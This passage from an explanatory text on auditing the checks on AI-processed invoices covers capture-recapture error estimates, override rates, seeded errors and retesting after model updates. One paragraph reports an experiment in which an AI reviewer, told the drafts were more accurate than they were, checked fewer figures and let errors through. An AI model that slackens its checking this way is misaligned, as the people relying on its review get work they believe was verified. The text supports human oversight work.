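Two checkers who examine the same batch separately can show roughly how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 60 errors and the other finds 50, with 40 in common, so together they find 70. The first checker found 40 of the second's 50 errors, or 80%. If the first checker also found 80% of all the errors in the batch, the total is 75 and about five remain.

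Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes this method to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it for proofreaders in 1975:

total errors ≈ a × b / c

Here a and b are the numbers of errors each checker found, and c is the number both found. Software engineers use the same idea to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. A common variant, the Chapman estimate, is (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1. It gives 74.9 in this case and still works when the checkers found no errors in common.

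The formula assumes that the checkers' misses are independent. When both tend to miss the same errors, they overlap more on the ones they find, and the estimate is too low. With an error correlation of about 0.41, close to the value assumed earlier for two clerks, a batch with 100 errors would produce the same counts of 60, 50 and 40. Thirty errors would remain undetected, six times the formula's estimate. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

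False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If five of the 60 invoices the first checker flagged were actually correct, the estimate should be 55 × 50 / 40, or about 69, instead of 75. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* points out that ecologists face this problem when they estimate animal populations from genetic samples, because a misread sample looks like an extra animal that nobody sees again.

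The two checkers also need to look for the same kinds of error. A sum check and a comparison of bank details will hardly ever flag the same error, so the formula would produce an enormous, meaningless total.

### What the logs can show

Logs take less effort than audits because the software can record them during ordinary work. The most useful figure is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". A rate above zero can also be too low. If an audit of the AI's unchecked forms finds errors in 2% and a clerk changes only 0.5%, the clerk can catch at most a quarter of the errors, even if every change is right.

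A high override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is good, since some changes will be wrong or trivial. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes recording the original output, the change, the reviewer, the reason and the time, and marking whether the reviewer changed the decision or only how it was expressed. Without that distinction, a reviewer who only corrected date formats would seem to catch many errors.

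Approval times can also reveal missing checks. If clerks typically approve an invoice in four seconds, they aren't opening the contract, though a typical time of one minute doesn't prove that they are. The company should compare these times with the length of the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving work at the usual pace, so the process still looks normal from outside after real review has stopped.

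More detailed logs may show how people rely on AI. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave them false information. In a trip-planning task, people who kept more of the false information typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept less pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes edited the text afterwards, and were more likely to read the task carefully before they started.

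Some people who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated and questioned its answers but accepted them anyway, so a pause in the log doesn't mean that somebody caught an error. Time pressure, inexperience or low motivation could also explain some of these patterns, and Liu and colleagues had too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. A company can use such signals to decide where to plant test errors or draw a larger audit sample, but they are too weak a basis for judging an individual clerk.

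Recording whether the checker opened the evidence is more informative. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures each against company filings. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment used an AI model, so it isn't direct evidence about clerks, but an accounts system could just as easily log whether a clerk opened the second page of an invoice.

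### Adding up the invoice example

The table shows how many of the 200 errors would remain under four arrangements if a reviewer missed 37% of each kind of error, recomputation and record matching each missed 10%, and two reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.4.

| Arrangement | Wrong amounts | Wrong bank details | Wrong cost categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attentive reviewer for everything | 30 | 18 | 26 | 74 |
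| Two reviewers for everything | 18 | 12 | 16 | 46 |
| Software for amounts and bank details, one reviewer for categories | 8 | 5 | 26 | 39 |
| The same software, two reviewers for categories | 8 | 5 | 16 | 29 |

Under these assumptions, software and one reviewer leave fewer errors than two people who read everything. The last arrangement leaves the fewest, but by the earlier cost test, preventing ten wrong categories is worth far less than the second reviewer's time.

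The ranking depends on the assumptions, as the next table shows. The third row uses the miss rates from Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment for amounts, bank details and cost categories, in that order.

| Change in the assumptions | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Software and one reviewer | Software and two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software catches 80%, not 90% | 74 | 46 | 52 | 42 |
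| Software catches 60% | 74 | 46 | 78 | 68 |
| Reviewers miss 18%, 23% and 69% | 74 | 53 | 61 | 52 |
| Reviewers miss 50% when they share the work | 74 | 70 | 39 | 38 |

If the software catches only 60% of wrong amounts and bank details, the company would do better with one attentive reviewer. If reviewers miss most wrong categories, the software still helps, but it prevents 13 errors instead of 35 because most of the remaining errors are of a kind it doesn't check for. If two reviewers each relax because the other is there, adding the second prevents almost no additional errors.

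The company can test each assumption separately.

| Assumption | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The AI gets 200 invoices wrong, in the stated proportions | Audit of a random sample of forms before any check |
| A reviewer misses 37% of errors | Seeded errors in ordinary work, counted by kind |
| Software misses 10% | Seeded errors in a test copy of the system, including omissions and outdated supplier records |
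| Two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.4 | The same seeded errors for both reviewers |
| Between 29 and 74 errors remain | Audit of a random sample of accepted invoices |

Testing the software first makes sense because it takes none of the clerks' reading time. The company can run thousands of altered invoices through a test copy overnight. The second table shows how much depends on the result.

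### When to redesign, drop or rerun a check

A check needs redesigning if it repeatedly misses the same kind of seeded error. If the sum check passes every invoice with a missing deposit, adding the company's payment records to the comparison will help, but running the check more often won't. A check also needs work if most of its alarms are false and clerks have started to dismiss them, or if the logs show that clerks paste the AI's value into a field they should fill in themselves.

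The company can drop a check that catches almost nothing the other checks miss. For example, the Claude Code testers refused hardly any of the dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed. A month without an alarm isn't enough reason to drop a check, because there may have been no errors to find. A few seeded errors would show whether the check still works.

Dropping all checks on an AI's output requires stronger evidence. Lijo gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it adds ten hours of work later. Checking is then worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain errors. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that threshold, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

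All of these measurements go out of date when the company changes its AI model, even for a better one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports the effect of replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with a newer version to judge search results. The newer model got 4.8% of the previously correct judgements wrong with one prompt and 11.5% with a prompt that split the judgement into steps. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal reliably identified which correct answers would become wrong.

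Suppose a new model fixes 150 of the 200 errors in the example and makes 50 new ones. The total falls to 100, but if the new errors are all dropped deposits, the sum check will miss every one. Before switching, the company should run both models on a fixed set of past invoices with known answers and compare the results invoice by invoice. It should then rerun the software checks with seeds based on the new model's mistakes.

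The reviewers need testing again as well. Lijo shows in a mathematical model of checking that someone who knows the AI has improved will sensibly spend less time on each draft, so the share of drafts with uncaught errors stays the same until the AI is good enough to need no checking. Real clerks may misjudge how much less checking is needed. If they have heard that the new model is excellent and read its forms half as carefully, more errors could get through than before, and only new seeds or a new audit would reveal the increase.
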